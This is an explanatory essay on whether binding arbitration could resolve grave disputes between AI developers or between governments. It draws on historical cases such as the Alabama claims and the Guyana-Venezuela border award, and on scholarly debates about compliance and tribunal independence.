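# Can binding arbitration settle serious disputes between AI developers or between states?

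## What binding arbitration is and what would count as success

In binding arbitration, the two sides of a dispute choose a neutral person or panel to hear their arguments, and promise in advance to obey the decision. Lawyers call the panel a tribunal and its final decision an award. Companies routinely use arbitration for contract disputes. States use it less, mainly for disputes over borders and over injuries that one country has done to another's citizens.

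Modern arbitration between states goes back to the Jay Treaty of 1794, in which Britain and the United States referred disputes left over from the War of Independence to three commissions. *Arbitration* (Brower 2007), an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law, describes their mixed results. The commission on the border with Canada reached a unanimous decision. The members of the commission on old debts to British merchants disagreed so badly that they stopped work in 1799, and the two governments settled the matter by treaty three years later. The commission on seized ships sat for eight years and made more than 530 awards to American claimants, who received over 11 million dollars. In 1872 a tribunal ordered Britain to pay the United States 15.5 million dollars for letting the Confederacy build and supply warships in British ports (the *Alabama* claims, after one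 of the ships). States took nearly a hundred more disputes to arbitration before the end of the century.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, could make the same promise to one another, and so could governments that compete over AI. It is harder to know whether they would keep it in a serious dispute. People discussing this can also easily misunderstand one another, because they confuse arbitration with several similar procedures and mean different things when they say that it works.

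### What arbitration is not

An arbitrator's award binds both sides, whereas a mediator helps them talk and may propose terms that either side can refuse. Brower notes that states settle the vast majority of their differences by non-binding diplomatic means of this sort.

Adjudication also ends in a binding decision, but one made by a standing court. For states, the main one is the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague. The UN Security Council and General Assembly elect its fifteen judges, and the parties to a case have little say over who hears it or what procedure is used. Other states can sometimes intervene, the hearings are public, and the judges may feel they are building up law for every UN member. Arbitrators usually sit in private, and the parties pick them, set their task and are often their only audience. Asaf Siniver, a political scientist, therefore treats arbitration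 as a hybrid that combines the control parties have in mediation with the binding result of a court. E-International Relations' *Review* of Siniver's 2024 book on border arbitrations is more critical, arguing that choosing the tribunal and drafting its instructions give the parties two more things to fight over, and that the loser can later use either one to attack the award.

Expert determination is narrower than arbitration. The parties to a contract name a specialist to answer one technical question and accept the answer as final. Two AI companies might ask an engineer whether a training run used more computing power than their contract allowed, but not whether such a breach excused the other company from its own obligations.

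Each of these can involve a rights dispute or an interest dispute. In a rights dispute, the parties disagree about what an existing rule or contract requires. In an interest dispute, they disagree about what the terms should be, and there is no agreed rule to apply. If several developers have signed a pacing agreement, a commitment to limit how fast they advance capabilities, then an accusation that one of them has broken it is a rights dispute. A disagreement about how slow the pace should be next year is an interest dispute.

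Tribunals mostly decide rights disputes, though the parties can ask them to go further. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, wrote its *Model Rules on Arbitral Procedure* (1958) as an optional template. The rules let the parties empower a tribunal to decide by what is fair, "as though it had legislative functions in the matter". Brower calls such instructions exceedingly rare in modern times.

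### One case from start to finish

The border dispute between Guyana and Venezuela has been through every stage of arbitration, yet it continues 127 years after the award.

Every arbitration requires the parties' consent. They can give it before any dispute arises, through a clause in a treaty or contract. The Commonwealth cites the model clause of the LCIA, a London arbitration institution, which covers any dispute connected with the contract, including one over whether the contract is valid. Parties can also consent after a dispute arises by signing a submission agreement, which sends that one dispute to a tribunal. Venezuela and Britain, which then ruled Guyana as a colony, consented this way. Both claimed the land between the Essequibo and Orinoco rivers, the United States urged them to arbitrate, and they signed a treaty in Washington in February 1897 to do so, according to the International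 Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 18 December 2020* (2020).

Under the Commission's model rules, a submission agreement must include at least the promise to arbitrate, the subject of the dispute, and a method for forming the tribunal. Most agreements also specify the applicable law, the language, and the place of the hearings.

Next, each side typically appoints one or two arbitrators, and either the parties or their appointees choose a president. A government that regrets its consent can try to stall by appointing nobody, so careful drafters name an outsider to fill any vacancies. Under the model rules, the President of the ICJ fills them on request after three months. Once formed, the tribunal rules on the limits of its own jurisdiction.

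The parties exchange written pleadings with their documents attached, then argue the case orally. If one party stays away, the tribunal can proceed without it, but under the model rules it may find for the party that appeared only if the claim is well founded in fact and law. Britain and Venezuela both took part. The tribunal gave a unanimous award after what Guyana's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *127th Anniversary of the Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899* describes as extensive written and oral submissions. Venezuela got the mouth of the Orinoco and the land on either side of it, and Britain got the land to the east, as far as the Essequibo. A joint commission marked the line on the ground between 1900 and 1904, and the British and Venezuelan commissioners signed an agreement on the resulting map in January 1905.

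An award is final. The loser cannot appeal on the ground that the arbitrators got the law or the facts wrong. What the loser can do is claim that the award is a nullity, which means that it never had legal force. The model rules list the grounds:

- the tribunal exceeded its powers
- one of its members was corrupt
- it gave no reasons, or seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure
- the agreement to arbitrate was itself invalid.

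Venezuela made such a claim in 1962, when it told the United Nations that the award came from a political deal made without its knowledge. Its evidence was a 1944 memorandum, made public in 1949, by Severo Mallet-Prevost, who had been one of its lawyers in 1899. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Guyana, Venezuela, and the Essequibo*, the memorandum alleged political pressure and backroom bargaining, and critics call it uncorroborated.

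Guyana and Venezuela argued the point before the ICJ in May 2026. Guyana's counsel, Nilüfer Oral, said that Venezuelan officials knew of every alleged defect by 1900. The award lacked written reasons, but a Venezuelan jurist had concluded in 1900 that the 1897 treaty did not require any. Oral also pointed to about sixteen maps from 1905 to 1962 that followed the 1899 line, as Guyana's Department of Public Information reported in *Venezuela's conduct in 1899-1962 showed acceptance of 1899 arbitral award*. Venezuela's attorney general, Arianny Seijó, answered that later conduct cannot cure a fraud, and that a country devastated by war could hardly have challenged the greatest naval power of the day, as Orinoco Tribune reported in *Venezuela to ICJ*.

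Venezuela's claim that the 1899 award was void took 56 years to reach a court. Britain and Venezuela signed an agreement in Geneva in 1966 on how to look for a solution. A joint commission failed, the parties froze the matter for twelve years, and from 1990 to 2017 UN envoys tried to bring them together. The Geneva Agreement let the UN Secretary-General choose the method if the parties could not, and in January 2018 he chose the International Court of Justice. Venezuela's president at the time, Nicolás Maduro, replied in a letter that the country had never accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In *Arbitral Award of 3 October 1899 (Guyana v. Venezuela)* (2020), the Court quoted the letter but held that Venezuela had consented in 1966 by letting the Secretary-General choose.

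Venezuela attended the 2026 hearings but did not concede the point. The Rio Times' *Venezuela Again Rejects Guyana Border Court* (2026) reports that on 20 November Venezuela's acting president, Delcy Rodríguez, rejected the Court and any decision it might make. Guyana's foreign minister expects a ruling in the first quarter of 2027, according to Infobae's *Guyana rechazó negociar con Venezuela sobre la disputada región del Esequibo* (2026), but the Court has not announced a date.

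### Who enforces an award

A company that wins an award but isn't paid can ask a court to enforce it, including a court abroad. Courts do this under the *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), or New York Convention, which applies to disputes between "persons, whether physical or legal", including companies. Article III, reprinted in training material from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, requires each member state to recognise awards as binding and enforce them. The winner can therefore take the award to a member state where the loser keeps money or data centres.

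The judge there does not rehear the case. To block enforcement, the loser has to prove one of a short list of defects. The list in the *New York Convention* (1958) begins with an invalid arbitration agreement and a party that had no proper notice or could not present its case. The International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA) stresses in its guide for judges that the list is exhaustive. A company also cannot avoid arbitration by going to court first, because the Convention says the court must send both parties to arbitration if one of them relies on a valid arbitration agreement.

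States have no comparable system. A tribunal that has decided a case between two governments cannot enforce its award, and it normally ceases to exist soon afterwards. If the losing state declares the award void, the winner usually has to return to diplomacy, and the loser in effect decides whether its own objection is valid. The parties can sometimes arrange a substitute for enforcement in advance. When Iran and the United States set up a claims tribunal in 1981, for example, they also set up a security account to pay awards against Iran.

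ICJ judgments have slightly stronger formal backing than arbitral awards. Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every member undertakes to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If it does not, the other party may go to the Security Council, which may recommend or decide on measures if it thinks them necessary. Garay, Hathaway and Zhang (2026), in *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma*, report that the Council has never done either, and they think the veto of its five permanent members is probably an important reason. Article 94 covers only the Court's judgments, so it does not help a state that holds an arbitral award. States have still complied with most awards.

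What arbitration can achieve in a dispute about AI depends largely on who the parties are. One developer might accuse another of breaking a pacing agreement. If both had signed an arbitration clause, the winner could ask national courts to enforce the award. A developer might also challenge a government, for example over an order to withdraw a model that the regulator considers unsafe. Companies arbitrate against states, mostly over foreign investments, but only where the state has agreed to it. By January 2006, 143 states had joined the World Bank's convention on investment disputes, but joining did not oblige them to arbitrate any case without further written consent. Finally, one government might accuse another of training a model that a treaty between them forbids. To enforce an award, the winner would rely on diplomacy, pressure, and any guarantees the two had set up beforehand.

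### Four measures of success

People use four tests of whether arbitration worked: whether the tribunal issued an award, whether the parties carried it out, whether the dispute ended, and whether it stayed ended. The same case can pass some of these tests and fail others.

The Jay Treaty commission on debts failed the first test because its members quit before finishing their work, though the two governments later ended the dispute by negotiating a settlement. The 1899 award passed the first test and, once the border was marked, the second. It then kept the border quiet for nearly six decades. It failed only the last test, and anyone assessing it in 1950 would have considered it a complete success.

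Compliance with an award is a matter of degree, since the loser may comply late or only in part. Even full compliance may not end the dispute. In 2020, the International Court of Justice noted in Guyana's case against Venezuela that a judgment striking down the 1899 award without drawing a new border might leave the two countries with no settled border and their dispute unresolved.

How long an award has to last depends on the subject. An award that settles a border has to last more than sixty years. Two AI companies that disagree about a single training run may need to comply for only a few months, after which the model is out of date and the dispute no longer matters.

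### Four meanings of "basic agreement"

A common doubt about arbitration is that it works only between parties who already have some basic agreement. That can refer to any of four things:

- The parties agree to submit the case. They have consented to let this tribunal decide this question.
- They agree on the rules. Both accept the treaty, contract or body of law that the tribunal will apply, however much they differ over what it means for them.
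- They share a wish to end the dispute. Each would rather have an answer, even a disappointing one, than go on quarrelling.
- They can both afford to lose. Defeat would cost money, land or pride, but nothing that either side regards as essential to its survival.

Parties can have some of these without the others. In the *Alabama* case, Britain at first refused to arbitrate because it thought its national honour was at stake. It later agreed to a tribunal and to rules on neutrality that favoured the American side and that other states had not yet generally accepted.

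The case of Guyana and Venezuela is stranger. On the Court's reading, they agreed in 1966 to a procedure that could send their dispute to judges, although Venezuela denies this. Both appeal to international law but disagree about how it treats an award that a country has lived with for sixty years. They do not both want judges to settle the dispute, since Venezuela wants only to negotiate, which Guyana refuses to do. The disputed territory is about two thirds of Guyana, which could hardly withstand losing it. Guyana brought the case anyway, presumably because it expects to win.

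## The view that arbitration works only between parties who already agree

Brower observes that states usually consent to a legal settlement only for disputes of secondary importance, where a political compromise would be awkward, costly or slow. Sceptics think this reflects a limit on what any tribunal can do. In their view, a neutral outsider can resolve a disagreement between parties who already accept most of the same things, but can do little for anyone else. An optimist could instead attribute the pattern to timidity, which better treaties and tribunals might overcome.

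### Courts apply the existing order

E. H. Carr, a British diplomat turned historian, gave the classic version of this view in *The Twenty Years' Crisis, 1919-1939*. The book, published in September 1939 just after war broke out, attacked the hope that courts and the League of Nations could replace force.

Carr reasoned that a court decides the parties' rights under existing law, which comes from an earlier political settlement that suited some states better than others. A state that is happy with the settlement can safely go to court, but one that wants to overturn it will lose because its complaint is about the law itself. Germany's main grievance in the 1930s was with the Treaty of Versailles itself, not with how other countries read it. The treaty had taken away some of Germany's territory and limited its army after the First World War. Germany wanted to be rid of it, and a judge applying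 the treaty could not have ordered that.

Carr also argued that a court is supposed to ignore which party is stronger, but in politics relative strength is a large part of what the parties are arguing about. A rising state that goes before a tribunal therefore gives up the use of its strength, the one thing it expects to win it better terms.

Carr thought arbitration would fail between states that wanted to keep the existing order and states that wanted to change it, even if they told the arbitrators to decide what is fair. A judge inside a country can draw on assumptions about fairness that most people there share, but an arbitrator between two such states has no shared assumptions to use and would be making law out of personal opinion.

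In his next chapter, on peaceful change, Carr looked to bargaining instead and took labour relations as his model. Workers who wanted higher wages had no legal right to them. They went on strike, employers learned how strong the workers were, and after years of this both sides became willing to use conciliation and even arbitration. So Carr did not rule out arbitration over new terms, but he thought it came late, once each side had a realistic idea of the other's strength.

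西平 (2017), in *イギリスにおける動態的国際秩序思考(⚒・完)*, a study of British thinking about change in the international order, finds that international lawyers between the wars had made most of these criticisms of their own field before Carr did.

Carr's argument depends on the second of the four meanings of "basic agreement", agreement on the rules. An arbitrator can rule on a breach of a pacing agreement, but has no rule to apply to a developer that never accepted a limit. Disproving Carr would require a case in which parties disagreed about what the rules should be, submitted that question to a tribunal before either had tested the other's strength, and then accepted the decision.

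Hans Morgenthau, a German lawyer who emigrated to the United States and became a leading theorist of power politics, wrote his doctoral thesis on the limits of international courts. He distinguished disputes, which are specific claims that lawyers can put into legal form, from tensions, which are wider conflicts over how power should be distributed. Both sides may be unable to state a tension as a claim. He compared a tension to an iceberg, with the dispute as the part above the water.

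A court can easily settle a dispute when there is no deeper tension between the parties. In other disputes, a minor question comes to represent the whole conflict. Suppose one government seizes a cargo of AI chips on its way to a rival. A court could probably say whether the seizure was lawful. But if everyone would take the ruling as a sign of who controls the chip supply, neither government may be willing to let the court decide, however simple the legal question is.

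For Morgenthau, then, arbitration depends on whether both sides can tolerate losing, and how much a loss would hurt them depends more on their relationship than on the issue in dispute. His claim is harder to test than Carr's. If a tribunal settles a dispute between rivals, a defender of Morgenthau can always say that there was no real tension behind it. A fair test would have to identify the tension beforehand, from evidence such as arms spending or threats of war, and then check whether the two sides arbitrated the dispute that represented it and whether the loser complied.

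### What governments refused to arbitrate

Treaties offer some evidence of what governments thought they could bear to lose. For most of the nineteenth century, governments made a separate agreement to arbitrate each dispute. Hudson notes in *The Permanent Court of Arbitration* that states hardly began to promise arbitration in advance until the middle of the century, and that these promises were usually very restricted.

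At the first Hague Peace Conference, in 1899, Russia proposed making arbitration compulsory for a list of fairly routine subjects, such as claims for money damages and treaties about posts and telegraphs. The draft exempted money claims that touched a state's vital interests or honour, but Germany still refused. Its chief delegate, Count Münster, told the American delegate Andrew White that Germany could mobilise its army faster than any other country, and that arbitration would only give its rivals time to prepare. The conference created the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which despite its name is a list of people willing to serve as arbitrators, and no state had to use it.

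The second conference tried again in 1907. Thirty-two delegations voted for compulsory arbitration on a short list of subjects, nine, including Germany's, voted against, and three abstained. The conference would not adopt a treaty over that much opposition. Instead, it issued a declaration saying the delegates were unanimous in accepting the principle of compulsory arbitration.

Meanwhile, in a treaty of October 1903, Britain and France had agreed to send legal disputes to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, provided that these did not affect "the vital interests, the independence, or the honour" of either country or concern the interests of third parties. The treaty did not name anyone to judge what counted as a vital interest, so each government could decide for itself. Many later treaties copied the vital-interests reservation.

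In August 1911, US President William Howard Taft's government signed treaties with Britain and France that covered any dispute a tribunal could decide by "the principles of law or equity". If the governments disagreed about whether a dispute qualified, a joint commission would investigate, and its finding would bind them if no more than one member dissented. The Senate removed the commission's power to decide this. It also exempted disputes over the admission of foreigners to the country and to its schools, US territory, the debts of individual American states, the Monroe Doctrine (the long-standing US policy against European interference in the Americas), and any other "purely governmental policy". It approved the amended treaties by 76 votes to 3 in March 1912, and Taft abandoned them.

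This record fits Morgenthau well. The three governments were on friendly terms, and the Senate still would not let outsiders decide which American interests were too important to arbitrate. But all these refusals concerned promises to arbitrate disputes nobody could yet foresee. A government that keeps a vital-interests reservation can still choose to arbitrate a grave dispute when one comes up, as Britain did over the *Alabama* after first objecting that its honour was at stake. The treaties show that states wanted to make that choice case by case. They are much weaker evidence about what happens once a state has agreed to go ahead. Even this narrower conclusion would be overturned by examples of states that promised to arbitrate everything, with no exemptions, and kept the promise when it meant losing something they cared about a great deal.

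### Easy promises are easy to keep

States comply with most arbitral awards and most treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argued that this record does not undermine the sceptics' view. They were answering a group of scholars, whom they called the managerial school, who held that states rarely break treaties on purpose. These scholars attributed most violations to unclear wording, a lack of capacity or changed circumstances. They therefore recommended better dispute resolution, technical help and openness, and considered punishment largely unnecessary.

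Downs and colleagues compare this to a school board member who cuts the budget for orchestra rehearsals, hears no more wrong notes at concerts than in a neighbouring district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore reflect a selection effect, in which case we can learn little from it about what would make states keep harder promises.

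They want to measure the "depth" of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They use a simple model to show why depth matters. In the model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains even more by cheating while the other complies, and as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With the numbers they chose, a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to protect a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat to end it forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

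Arms control gives this view some support. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers each side already had or was building. The second agreement left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more ambitious, and its members cheated on it. It allowed converted aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser was 20 percent over its announced size.

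Downs and colleagues have a harder time explaining the treaties from the end of the Cold War. One eliminated a class of missiles in Europe, and another cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent, with no provision for punishing violations. They reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so nobody can tell how much the treaties changed its behavior. That's a reasonable answer, though it also shows how hard depth is to measure. The missile treaty lasted only until 2019, when the United States left it after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden missile.

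Downs and colleagues are less pessimistic than Carr or Morgenthau, because they think enforcement can make up for a lack of agreement. In one of their cases, an international rule limited for more than twenty years the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged between three and thirty times the limit. In 1978 regulators required separate tanks for ballast water instead, and ports gained the power to detain any ship without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about 20,000 dollars a day. Nearly all shipowners installed the tanks, although they had strong reasons not to.

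The article is about treaties, but the same reasoning applies to arbitration awards. If parties send only minor disputes to arbitration, most losers will comply, and we learn nothing from this about whether they would comply in serious ones. A pacing agreement that held AI developers to the speed they had already planned would probably produce few violations, and losers would readily comply with awards. The basic agreement between the parties is again that both can accept losing, but this now depends on how severely defiance would be punished as well as on how much they would lose by complying. Evidence against Downs and colleagues would be a set of demanding agreements or awards that parties honoured for years when nobody could punish them for cheating. Statistical tests of selection can partly check this.

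### Tribunals that the parties control

Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, take a different sceptical view, that tribunals can be useful to states provided the states stay in control of them. They call a tribunal dependent if the parties pick its members for one dispute, as in ordinary arbitration, and independent if its judges sit for fixed terms and can hear a case against an unwilling state.

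They see a tribunal mainly as a source of information. Two states may both want to keep cooperating but disagree about what happened or what their treaty means, and neither will trust the other's experts. A neutral panel can hear both and give an answer. The loser accepts it if complying is less harmful to it than losing the relationship and the chance to use tribunals again. Arbitrators who want more work have a reason to make rulings both sides can tolerate, whereas a judge with a fixed term can follow a moral ideal or the interests of a third country.

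Their own example, the Chamizal dispute, shows how easily this can go wrong. The border between the United States and Mexico followed the Rio Grande. Under the treaties, the border moved if the river shifted gradually but stayed put if the river changed course suddenly. After a flood in 1864, the two countries could not agree on which had happened at the Chamizal Tract. Arbitrators divided the land in 1911, but the United States rejected the award, saying the arbitrators had disobeyed their instructions.

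For arbitration as a whole, Posner and Yoo used a catalogue of 467 cases between 1794 and 1989. It records whether the loser complied in only 220 of them. The loser complied in 206 of those, or 94 percent. If the loser failed to comply in every case with no information, the rate falls to 44 percent, so the true rate could be almost anywhere between the two.

Their most striking figures are for the International Court of Justice, where they sorted cases by how the states had consented. The rates come from very few cases:

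| How the states consented | Complied | Did not comply | No compliance data | Rate where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special agreement for the one dispute | 12 | 2 | 1 | 85.7% |
| Clause in an earlier treaty | 9 | 6 | 32 | 60% |
| General advance acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction | 4 | 6 | 20 | 40% |

Posner and Yoo expected this pattern, but more than half of the 92 cases have no compliance data, and the bottom row is based on ten cases. They also concede that states may send only their simple or low-stakes disputes to the Court by special agreement, in which case the type of consent doesn't cause the difference.

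World trade offers a closer comparison, because two systems dealt with largely the same subject. Until 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a losing country could block a ruling against it. Its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), removed that veto and added a standing Appellate Body. Losing defendants complied fully in 54 percent of GATT cases from 1980 to 1994 and in 73 percent of WTO cases from 1995 to 2000. The difference is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that making the tribunal more independent either helped or hurt compliance.

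Posner and Yoo have a weaker thesis, that there is no evidence that independent tribunals do better, and a stronger one, that they do worse. The stronger thesis depends on excluding Europe's two main international courts, one for European Union law and one for human rights. Both are highly independent, and states comply with about 80 percent of their judgments. Posner and Yoo exclude them because they consider Europe a political community, with shared loyalties and institutions that can enforce judgments and correct bad ones.

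Helfer and Slaughter (2005), in *Why States Create International Tribunals*, criticized these exclusions. They pointed out that the two European courts and the WTO's Appellate Body scored highest on both independence and effectiveness in Posner and Yoo's own table. They also thought the analysis missed factors more important than how judges are chosen, such as whether private people can bring cases and whether a ruling gives someone inside the losing country a reason to press for compliance. States also kept creating independent tribunals and using them more, which would be surprising if such tribunals worked against their interests.

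Helfer and Slaughter attribute this to credibility. A state makes its promises more believable by accepting judges it cannot control, because those judges will say so if it breaks them. States still limit the judges through appointments, the tribunal's design and professional norms, which Helfer and Slaughter call "constrained independence". They admit that Europe had liberal democratic governments and strong national courts, which other regions could not quickly copy, so the two sides are closer on this point than their tone suggests.

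Posner and Yoo's argument relies on basic agreement in the first sense, consent to a particular tribunal for a particular dispute, and on the parties' wish to keep dealing with each other. It does not require the parties to be friendly. One of their best examples of a dependent tribunal is the Iran-US claims tribunal, which was set up after the hostage crisis and resolved nearly all of some 3,900 claims. An independent tribunal would be evidence against their argument if it won compliance outside a political union, in disputes as hard as those that go to arbitrators.

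The WTO was the best candidate, and its later history partly supports both sides. The United States, which believed the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers, blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the body could no longer hear appeals. That is roughly how Posner and Yoo expected a powerful state to treat judges it could not control. The European Union, China and several other members responded in 2020 by agreeing to arbitrate appeals in disputes among themselves, using a standing pool of arbitrators, so that the loser still could not block the result.

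## The view that law can settle grave disputes

Between the world wars, many international lawyers thought that courts could decide far more disputes than governments let them. Hersch Lauterpacht, who taught at the London School of Economics and ended his career as a judge at the International Court of Justice, made the case most thoroughly. In *The Function of Law in the International Community* (1933), he argued that no dispute between states is by its nature unfit for legal decision.

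### Lauterpacht on "non-justiciable" disputes

Lawyers call a dispute justiciable if a court can decide it. Governments that wanted to stay out of court often said their dispute was political and therefore non-justiciable. Lauterpacht thought "non-justiciable" described only their unwillingness to go to court. He found four reasons behind the distinction between legal and political disputes and answered each one.

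Lauterpacht argued that a judge can always reach an answer, in reply to critics who said that international law has too few rules for judges to apply. If no rule supports a claim, the claim fails. Judges can also fill gaps by analogy, or from principles common to most national legal systems, as the statute of the ICJ's predecessor allowed. National judges do this all the time, and they don't refuse to decide a case because no existing rule covers it.

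A dispute's importance doesn't make it harder to reason about, although others said some disputes matter too much for law to settle. A quarrel over a province and a quarrel over a fishing boat may depend on the same treaty clause. Lauterpacht also objected to letting each government decide whether its own vital interests were at stake, since a government that can excuse itself whenever it likes hasn't committed itself to anything. He took the same position as a judge in 1957, in France's case against Norway over the repayment of loans from French investors. France had accepted the Court's jurisdiction except in matters that France itself considered domestic. Lauterpacht wrote in a separate opinion that an acceptance on those terms was invalid.

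Critics also worried that the correct legal answer might be unjust. Lauterpacht admitted that it sometimes would be, but he pointed out that judges can soften harsh results with doctrines such as the rule against abusing a right, and that governments can still agree on something better after the judgment.

Carr and Morgenthau pressed the remaining objection, that the gravest disputes are about what the law should be. Lauterpacht answered that a judge can decide these too, because a state that demands a change in the law has no legal right to it and so loses. He agreed that states also needed a way to change the law, but he did not think courts had to wait for one before deciding such disputes.

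Lauterpacht's answer is correct, but it shows only that a tribunal can always issue an award, which is the easiest of the four measures of success to meet. It does not show that the loser will comply or that the quarrel will end. A court in 1935 could have ruled that the Treaty of Versailles still bound Germany, and Germany would have rearmed anyway. An article in The Spectator (1947) on the newly created ICJ argued the opposite view, that rules of law cannot settle every dispute. It called "justiciable" and "non-justiciable" pretentious terms, and said the real problem was to work out which disputes a court could settle and then to get governments to submit them.

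Lauterpacht's point about unwillingness has held up better. A government's refusal to arbitrate depends on what it might lose, what it expects from the tribunal and what else it could do, and all of these can change. But a government may have an excellent reason to refuse, such as a possible loss it could not survive, and that reason remains even if lawyers classify it as unwillingness. Lauterpacht's side therefore needs cases in which a government refused on grounds of honour or vital interest, later agreed to arbitrate, and obeyed when it lost. Its favourite example is the *Alabama* arbitration.

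### The *Alabama* claims

Early in 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, Confederate agents went to London to buy ships that could cripple the North's trade. Britain declared itself neutral that May. *Swords into Plowshares* (Park, 2021) describes an English court ruling that British neutrality law prohibited fitting out and arming a warship for a foreign war, but not building one. The Confederates could therefore have a ship built in Britain and armed elsewhere.

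They did this with the *Alabama*. The Laird shipyard built it at Birkenhead, near Liverpool, under the pretence that it was for the Italian government. The American minister in London, Charles Francis Adams, asked Britain to detain the ship. Lord Russell, the foreign secretary, said he could not act without evidence, so the American consul in Liverpool collected letters by Confederate agents and sworn statements from sailors they had recruited. The ship left on what looked like a trial run, with guests on board, before the order to stop it arrived. It took on guns in the Azores in August 1862, with a mostly British crew. It captured about sixty Northern merchant ships and whalers over the next two years, until a Union warship sank it off Cherbourg in June 1864.

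Officials in British colonies helped other raiders, or at least did little to stop them. In Nassau, a Royal Navy officer inspected the future *Florida* and found guns, ammunition and a large Confederate flag, but a local judge let the ship go. The *Shenandoah* recruited sailors in Melbourne after its captain gave his word that it was not recruiting. It kept capturing American whalers after the main Confederate army surrendered in April 1865, because its captain believed the war was continuing. He learned only in August that all the Confederate armies had surrendered.

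Russell rejected arbitration in 1865. A later British government signed a convention in 1869 that would have sent the claims to a commission, but the US Senate rejected it by 54 votes to 1. Charles Sumner, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, told his colleagues that British help had doubled the length of the war, and that Britain owed half the war's cost, about 2 billion dollars. According to Park, Sumner also wanted Britain to hand over Canada and leave the Western Hemisphere. People in both countries talked of war.

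In 1871 commissioners from the two governments met in Washington. The Americans first asked Britain to express regret and agree on a sum to pay. The British would not admit that they had done anything wrong, and proposed arbitration instead. The Americans said they would accept only if the two sides first agreed on the principles the arbitrators would apply. The Treaty of Washington, signed on 8 May 1871, therefore contained three rules. A neutral government must:

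- use due diligence to stop anyone in its territory from fitting out or arming a ship that it has reason to believe will fight a friendly country, and to stop a ship adapted there for war from leaving
- not let either side in a war use its ports as a naval base, or to get more weapons or recruits
- use due diligence in its ports, and over everyone in its territory, to prevent breaches of these duties.

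Britain stated for the record that it did not think these rules had been law during the Civil War, but it agreed that the arbitrators should judge it as if it had promised to follow them. It also expressed regret that the ships had escaped. The London Gazette's *Decision and Award* records that the treaty sent the claims to five arbitrators. Britain and the United States each named one, and the other three came from Italy, Switzerland and Brazil.

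The arbitration nearly collapsed before anyone had argued the case. In its written case, filed in December 1871, the United States asked for compensation for the ships and cargoes that the raiders had destroyed, and also for higher insurance, the many American merchant ships that had moved to the British flag, and the prolongation of the war. Britain believed it had never agreed to arbitrate these additional claims, which became known as the indirect claims. When the tribunal met in Geneva in June 1872, Britain asked for an eight-month delay and was ready to abandon the arbitration if the indirect claims stayed in.

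Adams, now the American arbitrator, helped to find a solution. On 19 June the arbitrators announced that they had not decided whether the treaty covered the indirect claims, but that international law gave no basis for such compensation either way. The US government accepted this, and Britain dropped its request for a delay. Hamilton Fish, the American secretary of state, had never expected to collect the money. He could not drop the claims himself without angering the Senate, but he could accept the arbitrators' view that the claims had no merit.

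On 14 September 1872 the tribunal ordered Britain to pay 15.5 million dollars in gold, which Park puts at about 330 million in today's money. Four arbitrators signed the award, but the British arbitrator, Sir Alexander Cockburn, refused, according to the introduction to *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims (1872)*. Britain paid in full the following year. The New International Encyclopædia reports that the court Congress set up to distribute the money awarded only about 9.3 million dollars, so Congress created a second court in 1882 to hear more claims.

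### How much was still open at Geneva

A sceptic can say that Britain had lost before the tribunal sat. Russell had argued that Britain followed the law as it stood, but the treaty ruled out that defence. Once the arbitrators had to ask whether Britain used due diligence, they could hardly excuse it for the *Alabama*, because Adams had documented the ship's purpose before it sailed. On this reading, diplomats settled the interest dispute, over what neutral countries should have to do, and left the arbitrators to settle the rights dispute, over whether Britain had done it, and to decide how much Britain owed.

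The sceptic is right about the *Alabama* itself, but the arbitrators had to judge many ships, and Britain won on most of them.

| Ship | Was Britain liable? | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| *Alabama* | Yes | Unanimous |
| *Florida* | Yes | 4 to 1 |
| *Shenandoah*, before it reached Melbourne | No | Unanimous |
| *Shenandoah*, from Melbourne onwards | Yes | 3 to 2 |
| *Retribution* | No | 3 to 2 |
| *Georgia*, *Sumter*, *Nashville*, *Tallahassee*, *Chickamauga* | No | Unanimous |

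The official text in The London Gazette also lists five smaller vessels that the arbitrators left out for lack of evidence. By three votes to two, they refused to make Britain pay for the Union navy's pursuit of the raiders. They interpreted "due diligence" strictly, requiring a neutral country to take more care the greater the danger to the country at war. A government could not excuse itself by saying that its own laws gave it too little power.

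The case gives Lauterpacht less support on the largest open question, the amount of money. The arbitrators awarded about 3.2 million pounds, roughly 4 percent of the British government's annual revenue. Sumner's 2 billion dollars would have been more than five years' revenue. Britain went ahead only after the arbitrators had ruled out a sum on that scale. It was willing to risk an embarrassing loss but not a ruinous one, even though it had signed a treaty and a ruinous award was unlikely.

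It is harder to say what would have happened without a tribunal, but war between Britain and the United States was probably unlikely by 1871. Park writes that the arbitration averted war, and he thinks Britain accepted it partly because Canada's border was unfortified and the United States could easily have invaded. But the United States had disbanded most of its army and wanted to refinance its war debt with help from investors in London. Britain had come to want strict rules on neutrality because it owned the world's largest merchant fleet and, in late 1870, was in a crisis with Russia over the Black Sea. If that crisis had led to war, the Russians could have bought raiders in American ports and cited the *Alabama* as a precedent. Parliament had already passed a law in 1870 against building warships for foreign wars.

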